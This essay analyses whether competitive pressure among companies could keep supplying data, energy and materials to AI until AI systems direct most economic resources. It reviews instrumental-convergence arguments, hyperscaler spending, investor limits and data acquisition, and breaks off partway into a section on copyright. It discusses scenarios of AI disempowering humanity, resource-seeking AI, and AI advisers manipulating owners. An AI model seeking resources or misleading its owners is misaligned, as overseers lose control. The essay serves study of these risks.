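# How company growth could drive the supply of data, energy and materials to advanced AI

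## The argument and its terms

Advanced AI means AI systems able to do most of the work that skilled people do, including planning and managing. Today's strongest systems can do part of this work. AI systems need data to learn from and a great deal of physical equipment to run on, including chips, the buildings that house them, and power plants. Companies supply the data, the equipment and the raw materials used to make it. Some researchers think companies could keep supplying them until AI systems control most of the economy's resources, even if no AI seizes anything and no company intends this outcome. Each company would build a little more and hand a few more decisions to AI because it expected to earn more that way or expected a rival to do it first.

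The claim differs from an older and better-known one, that an AI would seek resources itself because they help with almost any goal. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) lists resource acquisition among the drives to expect in advanced systems. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) sets out a more general thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that some intermediate goals help with nearly every final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Even a machine built to make 32 paperclips could use spare matter and energy to recheck its count forever, if checking had no downside. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) repeats a speculation by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. Levent Alpöge,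 a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof in November 2026 with the company's AI, Claude, as *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported. Claude didn't need to seize computers because a company had already supplied them. This single case doesn't refute Bostrom, who had in mind a machine that nobody could overrule. The two arguments also differ on competition. In the company argument, rivalry is why the acquisition of resources continues, whereas Bostrom's clearest case is a superintelligence without rivals, and he allowed that agents facing rivals of similar power might not find further acquisition worthwhile.

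The company version has a shorter history. In *Ascended Economy?*, published on Slate Star Codex in 2016, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined an economy of "robot companies with robot workers owned by robot capitalists". In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described people gradually losing control, with investors who still "own" profitable corporations but whose advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money has some effect on the world. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) focused on competition among companies rather than the goals of any single AI. In his story, this competition ends in a "production web" of automated firms that trade with one another and no longer need people. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued that economies, states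 and cultures serve people largely because they depend on people's work and thought. People could therefore lose control without any AI seeking power, if machines outcompeted them for that work. By October 2026 the idea had reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*.

### Five premises

The argument breaks into five claims, and it needs all of them.

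1. Companies gain by giving AI more resources, and a company that holds back loses ground to those that do not.
2. Companies can obtain the resources at scale.
3. Companies let AI systems decide how to use the resources.
4. The resulting industry can keep expanding with little human labor and little human demand.
5. This harms people, and no financial, physical, legal or political limit stops it in time.

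The first two premises alone describe nothing worse than a large, perhaps overbuilt industry. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance and treated them as independent would give the conclusion about a 33% chance. But the premises are linked, because if AI becomes good enough to run an industry without people, companies will also be more willing to let it run things. The same odds on each premise should therefore make the conclusion somewhat more likely than 33%.

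Nothing in the list concerns what an AI wants, so the argument avoids a dispute about the older one. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that money would serve many of his goals but says he still would not rob a bank for it. Power could likewise be useful to an AI without the AI pursuing it, let alone pursuing it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is what the older argument has to establish. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it may predict little, except about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. The company argument can leave this dispute open, because companies can build data centers whether or not the software running in them has any ambitions.

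A drawback of the company argument is that it requires owners, managers, customers and voters to keep agreeing, or at least not to object, for years, whereas a superintelligence that takes what it needs does not require anyone's agreement.

### Competitive pressure, rival resources and bottlenecks

A company has a growth incentive when its owners, lenders or managers gain from higher expected profit or market share. Even a monopolist can have this incentive. A company with rivals may also face competitive pressure, which is the loss it expects if it holds back while they do not. A board can feel this pressure even when no loss would in fact follow, and every board in an industry can feel it while wishing that all the companies would slow down together.

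Critch compares competitive pressure to a control loop, a feedback process that keeps a system on course when something disturbs one part of it. He argues that whether managers or engineers lose their jobs to software first makes little difference to the outcome, because slower ways of producing things lose out in either case. Leggett, in *Feeding the Beast*, goes further, treating the corporate market as a superintelligence that already exists. On this view, investors put money where the return is highest, managers who pursue anything else risk their positions, and returns on capital depend on constantly acquiring natural resources and data. This overstates how companies behave, since they also cut budgets, return cash to shareholders and go bankrupt. But Leggett does identify an assumption that the first premise depends on, which is that firms that expand keep attracting the capital to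 expand again.

These resources are of two kinds, rival and non-rival. A resource is rival if one person's use of it denies it to others. Land and electricity are rival, because a megawatt-hour that runs servers cannot also heat houses. Data is mostly non-rival, because people can still read a library's books after a company has copied them to train a model. So if AI crowds people out of anything physical, it will do so by using land, energy and materials rather than by collecting data.

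Resource accumulation is growth in all the data, energy, equipment and materials that go into running, training or building AI. The scarcest of these inputs is the bottleneck, which limits how fast the whole can grow. A site with ten thousand chips but enough power for only two thousand can run two thousand, and adding more chips doesn't change that. So no single total, whether of dollars spent or chips sold, measures resource accumulation.

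### Using, directing and owning

AI can command a resource in three different senses, and much of the disagreement about this argument comes from confusing them. Suppose a hyperscaler builds a data center, a building full of servers with a high-capacity connection to the electricity grid. Hyperscalers are companies, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, that run very large data centers.

At first, people run the data center. They choose the site, sign the electricity contract and decide whose computing jobs go on which machines. AI models use the building in the sense that they run on its servers, but they do so as tools of the staff and customers. This stage requires only the first two premises, that the company expects to gain from building and that it can find the land, power and chips.

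Then the company gives an AI system the job of scheduling the work. The system does this better than the staff did, so the company also lets it buy electricity hour by hour, then order replacement chips, and after some years decide where to build the next data center. The servers are the same and the same shareholders collect the dividends, but the company has delegated, in the sense that AI now determines how the resources are used and people check few or none of its decisions. This is the third premise, and it can come true without any new construction. A company can also double its data centers while people go on making every important decision, so construction by itself is poor evidence that AI directs anything.

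In the last stage, the AI owns the building. No person or human-controlled company holds the title, and the AI decides how to spend the income. The first three premises are not enough to reach this stage. The law would also have to allow AI ownership, or someone would have to find a way around it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses one possible route, a type of corporation for AI agents called an A-corp, which would accumulate resources if it did well. A human owner of an A-corp might choose to give its AIs a salary in the form of permission to use some of the assets for their own goals. That arrangement falls somewhere between directing and owning. For an AI owner to be independent of people, the fourth premise must also hold, because an owner that hires human electricians and sells to human customers can lose both.

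Ownership may matter less than it seems, however. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that a competitive AI economy would not by default leave people in charge, even in the most favorable case, where humanity enters the age of advanced AI owning all the capital, the rule of law holds, and everyone could in principle live on the returns. If so, AI would not need to own anything for the argument about company growth to hold, as long as it directed nearly everything.

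Most shareholders today do not run the companies they own, and they still get paid. Likewise, an AI that manages a data center faithfully for its owners takes nothing from them, however many decisions it makes. Having an AI direct their assets becomes a loss for the owners when they can no longer tell whether it is serving them, as with Christiano's investors, or when they can tell but cannot do anything about it.

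### What would count against each premise

The first premise fails if companies can hold back without losing ground. This could happen if a large firm cut its AI budget and kept its customers, its best staff and its access to capital. It could also happen if the biggest spenders ended up with the debts and the firms that waited bought the same capacity from them cheaply. If either pattern lasted, competition would give companies a reason to be cautious. High spending alone does not prove the premise, since companies also spend heavily on investments that turn out to be mistakes.

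The second premise, that companies can get the resources, would be refuted if the supply of some input stayed flat for many years while buyers bid up its price and engineers looked for substitutes and found none. Delays do not refute it. A queue for grid connections slows construction, but it also raises the reward for anyone who can shorten the queue.

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that give it up. Companies that kept people in charge of the large decisions and did just as well would count against this prediction. Companies could also delegate widely to AI without harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. A company whose AI places every order has given up little control if its board can quickly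 rewrite the AI's instructions. The number of decisions that machines make is therefore a weak test of how much control people have given up. A better test is whether people can still reverse those decisions without unacceptable losses.

The fourth premise is the furthest from present conditions. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. They put the share of GDP that goes to pay for labor at around 60%, roughly where it has been for over a century. Both shares would be far lower in an economy that expanded with little human labor or demand. The premise would fail if the industry needed even one human task that machines could not learn, because the industry could then grow only as fast as people did that task. It would also fail if automated companies could sell more only when households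 bought more, because the industry would then still depend on households.

The last premise makes two claims, and evidence could count against either. On the claim about harm, Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which AI outbids them for land, energy and materials until they struggle to afford necessities. Cheap food, housing and power alongside a rapidly growing AI industry would be evidence against absolute disempowerment, but not against relative disempowerment, which they think general prosperity could hide.

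Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. People in them slide toward catastrophe without organizing, striking or voting against it, which history gives little reason to expect. This objection is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider people using the state to protect their economic position but expect companies to use their growing wealth to push policy the other way. The two sides therefore disagree about which force is stronger. Jedlička's alternative includes major social conflict. Permanent disempowerment is still a demanding condition, because *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines it as requiring both that people lose their influence and that they never again have a realistic means of restoring it. Christiano expected that some states might slow AI down, but that they would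 then quickly fall behind economically and militarily. A country that restricted AI's share of its land and power for a decade and stayed about as rich and secure as its neighbors would be strong evidence that he was wrong.

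## Why companies keep spending on AI

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure (long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and power equipment) in the third quarter of 2026. That was 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, up from the about $640 billion planned in January. With SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI, the total is as much as $828 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. For comparison, the United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defense. Some of the companies' spending has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in capital expenditure in the third quarter.

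Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, studied 510 large American companies from 2016 to 2025 and traced the technology sector's heavy spending to fewer than six of them. Across the whole group, companies that used AI more did not invest noticeably more in equipment. The first premise, that companies gain by giving AI more resources and lose ground by holding back, therefore has to be tested mainly on those few firms. An insurer worried about its rivals' AI, for example, can rent AI from one of those firms instead of investing in its own equipment.

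### Profit, fear and ambition

An executive may approve a data center because it should make money, because the company could otherwise lose a business it already has, or because the executive wants to be the one who builds the technology. What would slow the spending depends on the motive. A company that wants profit should build less when customers order less, while a company protecting an existing business should feel less pressure to build if its rivals cut back. A founder who is set on building the technology may continue in either case.

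The reason executives give most readily is profit. In early 2026 Anat Ashkenazi, the finance chief of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said that freeing up capital would help "turn this flywheel of making investments to drive future growth" (Futuriom, *Can Google Keep Its Balance with Gigantic Capex?*, 2026). According to Fitzgerald, Amazon told investors in October that its cloud division could grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years and reach a trillion dollars in yearly revenue within five to ten years. Meta's case depends more on hope. Its Muse AI is expensive to run, and the company expects a profit once it has cut that cost more than tenfold and revenue has come in.

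Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, has been open about his fear of building too slowly. In September 2025 he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but he thought "the risk is higher on the other side", Fortune (2025) reported. Google has an older business to protect. Even though its cloud revenue had just risen 82%, analysts on its July 2026 earnings call asked whether it had ceded the frontier to OpenAI and Anthropic, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had to argue that it wasn't falling behind, according to The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race*.

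In August 2026 Zuckerberg also published a long essay about bringing superintelligence to everyone and defended the enormous spending it would take (Washington Examiner, *Zuckerberg announces $1 billion data center fund*, 2026). His ambition counts for more because he holds 60.6% of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders cannot outvote him (Rijo, *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*, 2026). In October the company introduced a class of non-voting shares, which lets it raise money without diluting his control (Hoffman, *Meta's new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*, 2026). The shares aren't clear evidence that he is pursuing a mission, though. Without them, Meta could still have raised about $700 billion before he lost his majority, and they would also help him pay a possible California wealth tax (Gerut, *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave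 California*, 2026).

Statements like these are limited evidence of companies' motives, because executives have good reason to describe spending to shareholders as an opportunity. Fitzgerald counts how often executives mention superintelligence on earnings calls, and the October count was zero for Amazon and Google. Of the three motives, the company argument depends most on fear, because a company that only wanted profit could stop spending whenever the returns looked poor.

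### How large a lead has to be

Whether fear is justified depends on how much a company gains by outspending its rival. In a made-up example, two companies share a market worth 100, and each gets half when they spend the same. Each spends either 30 (high) or 10 (low). The table shows what a company earns if the higher spender takes 80 of the market and if it takes only 65.

| Spending | Earnings if a lead takes 80 | Earnings if a lead takes 65 |
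|---|---:|---:|
| Both spend little | 40 | 40 |
| The company spends a lot, its rival little | 50 | 35 |
| The company spends little, its rival a lot | 10 | 25 |
| Both spend a lot | 20 | 20 |

When a lead takes 80 of the market, the company earns more by spending a lot, whatever its rival does. It earns 50 rather than 40 if the rival spends little, and 20 rather than 10 if the rival spends a lot. The rival reasons the same way, so both spend a lot and earn 20 each, although each would earn 40 if both spent little. When a lead takes only 65, spending little earns more whatever the rival does, so there is no race. At 70, the two choices earn the same, because the extra 20 of market that a lead brings equals the extra 20 of spending.

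The example assumes the market stays at 100, which real companies would dispute. If high spending by both companies enlarged the market to 150, each would earn 45, more than if both held back. Amazon makes this kind of claim when it forecasts a trillion-dollar cloud business. A company can therefore spend heavily because it is trapped in a race or because the spending creates new business, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which.

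The financial benefit of a lead is easier to measure for AI models than for data centers. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between AI models by changing a line of code. The typical leading model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. About four fifths of the loss went to rivals' newer models. They estimate that a company that stopped releasing models would lose its share at a rate equivalent to about 87% a year. If every company selling closed models stopped improving them, each would still lose around 41% a year to open-weight models, which anyone can download.

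This looks more like 80 than 65. But OpenRouter's customers are the ones most willing to leave, and big enterprises with negotiated contracts don't buy there. Even on OpenRouter, leading models lose share fastest in programming and don't lose any in translation. Amazon can also rent the servers in its data centers to whichever developer is ahead, so when one model overtakes another, Amazon loses less money than the developer that fell behind.

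Investors had a chance to price in a general slowdown in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for one and other AI leaders backed him. *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that on the next trading day Nvidia, which sells AI chips, fell more than 3%, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose between 1% and 2%. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, reasoned that the hyperscalers could stop building and collect the returns on what they already had, which is the move from 20 to 40 in the example. The evidence from that day is mixed, however, because Amazon fell, oil was above $108 a barrel, and markets expected a rise in interest rates. Luria also doubted that a slowdown was under way, because he thought that either everybody races or everybody slows.

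### What customers get out of the race

If two competing companies both spend little, they may be richer, but their customers may be worse off. Zhang and colleagues point out that a developer who improves a model takes some of its profit from rivals. That profit adds nothing to society's total, so it encourages too much investment. But buyers also keep some of the benefit of a better model, and because the developer can't collect that part, it invests too little. Holding rivals' strategies fixed, they estimate that the profit taken from rivals is 0.74 times the benefit that buyers keep, so on this measure the race produces too little investment. The ratio ranges from 0.15 to 0.89, depending on how sensitive buyers are to price and how high profit margins are. When they simulated a race in which companies react to one another, a planner acting for society released models more often than competing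 companies did, and a cartel released them less often. The simulation gives clear results only for some costs of releasing a model.

The comparison leaves out costs to anyone other than rivals and buyers, such as higher electricity bills near a data center, pollution, lost jobs, the damage from a financial crash and any risk of people losing control of AI. It also concerns the release of better models, so it can't show whether $740 billion is a sensible amount to spend on equipment. The result is consistent with the company argument, because customers who are pleased with each new model are part of the reason the spending continues.

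### Contracts that outlast a change of mind

Google could not have quickly stopped spending on AI in October 2026. According to Fitzgerald, at the end of the third quarter it had $924 billion in future purchase commitments for computing capacity, inventory and energy, as well as $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. The purchase commitments are about four and a half times the most it plans to spend on capital expenditure this year. Meta has agreed to pay 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, and to lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029.

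Commitments like these can make it sensible for a company to finish a project it regrets starting. Suppose finishing a half-built data center costs another 40, and the center will then bring in only 30 after running costs over its lifetime. A company free to walk away should do so. But if contracts oblige it to pay 25 of the 40 whether or not it finishes, walking away loses 25 and finishing loses only 10, so it should finish.

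Spending commitments can keep spending high for some time after the original reason for it has gone, but not forever. Contracts expire, suppliers agree to renegotiate, and companies can resell capacity they don't need. Commitments could also make the eventual cut deeper, because a company that can't reduce its committed spending has to make all of its savings on projects it hasn't signed for yet.

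### Whether the spending pays for itself

A data center pays its way if each year's revenue covers depreciation, the cost of capital, and running costs such as electricity and staff. Depreciation is the value that equipment loses as it ages or as better equipment replaces it. The cost of capital is the return that lenders and shareholders could get elsewhere for a similar risk.

Google's spending indicates the size of this hurdle. In the third quarter, about 65% of its technical investment went to servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest to data centers, which last seven to 40 years. If $100 billion were divided the same way, with buildings that last 20 years and a 10% cost of capital, the investment would have to bring in about $23 billion in its first year on top of its running costs. If better chips made the servers worthless after three years, the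 figure would be about $33 billion. At $23 billion per $100 billion invested, the four hyperscalers' spending for 2026 would have to bring in roughly $165 billion a year, although some of that would come from businesses other than AI.

Reported profits are slow to show whether this is happening. A company pays for its servers at once but deducts the cost from its profits gradually, so profits are still growing at all five of the hyperscalers that the research group Epoch AI tracks, even as their cash runs down. Their revenue is growing too. *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (Murugaboopathy and Dogra, 2026) reported that by July the hyperscalers were beginning to show returns on their AI investments.

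Companies that develop the models have a harder time recovering their spending. A training run for a leading model costs between $100 million and $1 billion, and Zhang and colleagues calculate that the model would need yearly sales of roughly $0.3 to $3 billion within a month of launch to repay it. A single model doesn't have to repay the whole cost, because the developer reuses its data and methods in the next one, and that knowledge loses only about 40–50% of its value a year. OpenAI's revenue, which was running at $10 billion a year in June 2025, has been growing about threefold a year. Even so, after paying for the computing that served their users in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic did not have enough revenue left to cover the value their models lost that year. Those estimates use depreciation rates at or above the high end of what Zhang and colleagues measured. OpenAI's shortfall could disappear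 if the cost of serving people who don't pay were left out, and both companies show a surplus at the depreciation rates that official statistics use for software.

AI companies ultimately need customers outside their own industry. Yu and colleagues found that 11% of S&P 500 companies had built AI deeply into their business by 2025 and that another 10% were using it in production. Two thirds of these adopters were technology companies. The adopters had higher profit margins than other firms but no more revenue per employee. The remaining 79% could still become customers, but a hyperscaler whose servers last six years can't wait very long for them to do so.

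Low revenue today would not by itself make the boom a bubble. In economics, a bubble is the part of a price that expected earnings can't justify, such as the extra someone pays only because they expect to resell to a more eager buyer. Wang and Chen (2026) argue in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that, as of May, prices were bubble-like among private model developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data center projects, but had real support at the largest infrastructure suppliers. They point to Nvidia's $75 billion of data center revenue in a single quarter. That is weak evidence that the spending pays off, because Nvidia's revenue is largely the spending itself and would be just as high in the last quarter before a crash.

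### Investors as a limit

For years the largest technology companies hardly needed investors' permission to build, because their existing businesses paid for it. According to Fitzgerald, the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which is the cash left from their operations after capital expenditure, was $62 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year before. In the third quarter only Microsoft's was positive. Epoch AI finds that hyperscalers' capital expenditure has been growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash by about 23%, so the gap between spending and operating cash should widen unless one of these trends changes.

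Forecasters expect the gap to widen. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. The research firm TrendForce, which also counts Oracle and four Chinese companies, expects more than $1.5 trillion, up from $957 billion this year, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. S&P Global Ratings, which grades companies' debt, expects six American companies to spend over $1.3 trillion in 2027, according to the Chinese news outlet 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026). It expects their cash flow to be negative this year and next, and not to recover until 2029. From here on, the companies have to cover the gap with savings, which can run out, or with money from lenders or new shareholders, who can refuse.

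Shareholders have started to object. In July Alphabet's shares fell more than 7% in a day after it raised its spending plans and reported its first negative free cash flow since its 2004 listing (Fortune, 2026). Meta's shares fell 7% on October 22, when it also reported negative free cash flow (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). On October 30 the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because of AI spending and partly because of a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. A worse day followed on November 5, when the S&P 500 fell 4.4% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). That fall had a political cause as well as a financial one, because voters had rejected data centers in the midterm elections two days earlier (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*).

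Spending plans barely changed between July and October. The top of the four companies' combined range for 2026 slipped from $745 billion to $740 billion because Microsoft was waiting for late deliveries. Meta raised the bottom of its range and said it expected to keep "investing aggressively". *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon each signalled that they would keep spending heavily on data centers and chips. All of these statements came before November 5, so they can't show how the companies responded to the steepest fall.

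A lower share price doesn't reduce a company's cash. Meta still had over $82 billion in cash and securities when its shares dropped. The price starts to matter when the company wants to sell new shares, because it must then give up a larger stake for each dollar it raises. Meta now plans to sell up to $95 billion of stock to pay for AI, the largest share sale in its history, according to *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow* (Almazora, 2026). Non-voting shares protect Zuckerberg from being outvoted, but investors can decline to buy them.

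Investors' reactions to AI spending have also been mixed. In the July results season, Microsoft rose 15%, its best day since 2008, after holding its spending forecast steady, while Amazon rose more than 10% in late trading, according to Wealth Professional's *Big Tech's AI spending clouds the earnings picture*. Amazon's spending forecast had risen from $200 billion to $220 billion since January. So investors were willing to reward a company for spending more if they liked the rest of its results. If finance does become a limit, lenders may impose it first. Manish Kabra, a strategist at the bank Société Générale, advised watching the cost of insuring hyperscalers' debt against default rather than the companies' earnings per share.

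Governments could loosen the limit. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in 2025 that AI companies were seeking public money and becoming too big to fail, with taxpayers bearing part of the risk. Its examples include federal sites that the US Department of Energy had picked out for data centers. Offering land is much less support than rescuing a bankrupt hyperscaler, but a government that regards AI as a national priority might be reluctant to let one collapse.

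### What a crash would leave behind

Heavy losses would hurt shareholders and lenders, but the data centers would remain. In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than anyone needed. Global Crossing, which had built a network linking several continents, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. Its shareholders lost everything, but the cables kept carrying traffic, and Singapore's ST Telemedia owned a majority of the reorganized company when it emerged from bankruptcy nearly two years later. Zuckerberg called an AI bubble "quite possible" and pointed to companies that had overbuilt, collapsed and left valuable assets behind, Windows Central reported.

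After a bankruptcy, a new owner can make money where the old one couldn't. If somebody bought the $100 billion investment described above for $30 billion, it would need to bring in only about $7 billion a year beyond its running costs, instead of $23 billion, so the servers would keep running. But cheap second-hand capacity is also a good reason not to build more, and telecom companies cut their investment sharply after their crash. Bankruptcy therefore preserves what companies have already accumulated but keeps them from adding to it, perhaps for years.

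The interruption would matter more for AI than it did for telecoms, because fiber lasts for decades and servers last about six years. If a crash kept investors away for six years, most of the servers would reach the end of their expected lives and not be replaced, leaving mainly the buildings and grid connections. A crash that lasted a year or two would mainly change who owned the servers.

Even so, a short crash would count against the first premise if the new owners were companies that had waited. No hyperscaler has waited so far. Even Microsoft, the only one of the four with cash left over in the third quarter, plans to spend about $170 billion this year. Apple might be a better company to watch, since Yu and colleagues say it is widely seen as lagging its peers in adopting AI. But it sells phones rather than computing power, so it has less to lose by waiting.

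## How AI companies obtain data

Data has been easier for AI companies to get than anything else they need, which supports the second premise. They copied much of it for free, bought more cheaply, and found substitutes when good text looked likely to run short. The most likely exception is specialized data that only a few owners hold.

### What data does in training

A language model learns by guessing the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. After each batch of guesses, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token a little more likely next time. The model can therefore learn only from patterns in its data. A witness for Meta said that a model trained only on social media posts would be bad at writing computer code, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms,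 Inc* (2025), a lawsuit that thirteen authors brought against the company.

Quality matters as well as quantity. One of Meta's experts called books "long but consistent", which makes them good for teaching a model to handle long inputs, and most books are better written than most web pages. According to the same court's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Anthropic tested using more, fewer or different books, then trained each model on only some of those it had collected.

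One developer's use of data usually leaves it available to others, so a publisher can sell the same archive to five developers. Sources of data also overlap. Thousands of web pages explain how photosynthesis works, so a developer loses very little if one of them is off limits. Electricity can be harder to replace. If the only electric utility in a region refuses to connect a company's data center, the company has to find its own power or build somewhere else.

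### Public text and the forecast that it would run out

Meta took about two thirds of the training data for its first two Llama models from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies web pages and gives the copies away. The people who wrote those pages were not paid. They may find the resulting chatbots useful, but those who depend on readers for income can lose money, because a chatbot often summarizes a page for someone who then never visits it.

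*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) originally forecast that developers would exhaust high-quality text by 2026. The researchers, most of them at Epoch AI, pushed the date back in 2024, partly because developers had learned to get more out of the same text, sometimes by training on it several times (Fortune, 2024). That year, Epoch AI estimated the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If trends continued, training sets would match that stock between 2026 and 2032. New writing could not postpone this for long. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, told Semafor that online data was growing by about 7% a year while training data was tripling.

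It is too early to say whether the forecast was right. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, roughly an eighth of the estimated stock, and some of those were already synthetic. If the largest training sets kept tripling each year from there, they would pass 300 trillion tokens in the spring of 2027, well within the forecast range. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the size of theirs. It matters more whether models stop improving when human text runs short, and Villalobos and colleagues never claimed that they would. They suggested that developers could turn to synthetic data, other more plentiful kinds of data, and methods that learn more from each token. Developers have since done much of this, and their models are far better than those of 2024.

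Website owners have tried to withdraw their text. A site can use a file called robots.txt to list the crawlers (programs that copy web pages) it wants to keep out, although a crawler can ignore the request. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the sites behind C4, a widely used training set drawn from Common Crawl. Within one year, new robots.txt restrictions came to cover about 5% of all the text in C4 and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sites.

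Losing access to websites that opt out seems to do little harm to a developer's models. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan et al., 2025) compared models trained with and without these sites and found almost no difference in general knowledge. The models did get worse at specialized subjects such as biomedicine when their training data excluded the major publishers. These models were small, with 1.5 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest ones. The findings fit the idea that a refusal hurts a developer only when few others hold the same information. Blocking also doesn't remove copies that developers have already made.

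### Books

According to *Bartz*, Anthropic could have bought books from many places from the beginning, but in 2021 and 2022 it downloaded more than seven million pirated copies to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "legal/practice/business slog". In 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had led partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to get "all the books in the world". Turvey sent publishers an email or two about licenses and let the conversations lapse. Anthropic then bought millions of print books, many of them used, and its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Sales of used copies earn money for booksellers but not for authors.

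Meta tried to license books for AI training, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. Price alone is unlikely to have deterred the company, since this budget was tiny compared with the $460 billion to $1.4 trillion it expected generative AI to bring in over ten years. But Meta struggled to find sellers, because individual authors usually hold the licensing rights, no organization sells them on behalf of all authors, and the publishers that do hold rights hold them only for particular regions. Meta ended up downloading pirated books from collections known as "shadow libraries". A single seller of book rights might have made licensing easier for Meta and more profitable for authors.

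### Why publishers sell

News and magazine publishers own large archives and are easier to find than half a million individual authors. In November 2026 the magazine publisher Condé Nast signed a multi-year license with Meta, according to *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026). Anthropic had relied on the argument that it didn't need permission, but that same month it paid a news publisher, the Associated Press, for the first time, according to *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026).

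A publisher may sell its data even if it expects AI to take its readers. Suppose ten publishers have similar archives, and a developer needs any five of the archives to build a news chatbot. Once the chatbot exists, every publisher loses 3 million dollars a year because readers leave, whether it sold or not. The developer offers each publisher 1 million a year. If at least five others are selling, a publisher loses 3 million by refusing but only 2 million by selling. If all ten reason this way and sell, each ends up 2 million a year worse off than if all had refused. Refusing makes sense for a publisher only if exactly four others are selling, because its refusal then prevents the chatbot, but a publisher can't easily know how many others are selling.

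Publishers would do better by bargaining together, and some are trying to. The New York Times has joined SPUR, a coalition that wants common standards for licensing deals (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). But a coalition has to keep its members from making separate deals, and competition law may stop them from agreeing on a price. Publishers can also sue instead of selling, but a lawsuit can still end in a sale. The Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial deal (Tobitt, 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*).

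Small publishers have the weakest position. Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent publisher Man of Many, said that anyone who expects licensing to save publishers is "absolutely kidding themselves". In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), he described News Corp's deal with OpenAI as an exception that other publishers mistake for the norm.

AI licensing deals are changing in a way that could help publishers. Rob Kelly, who had logged 99 deals by September 2026, finds that training is becoming less prominent in them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Chatbots need new articles to answer questions about current news, and old copies of the web don't contain them. Publishers can withhold new articles, which gives them more bargaining power than they have over their archives.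 Yahoo became the first customer of a collective scheme in which payment depends on how much of an article the AI uses and whether it credits the publisher, according to Deck's *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (2026). Developers are still interested in training rights, however. Google was reportedly seeking broader permissions that would include them, according to MediaPost's *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (2026).

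### Copyright

Bargaining power also depends on whether a developer needs permission to copy a work. In the United States, the fair use defense allows some copying without the owner's consent. To decide whether it applies, judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of the work the defendant copied and the effect on the market for it.

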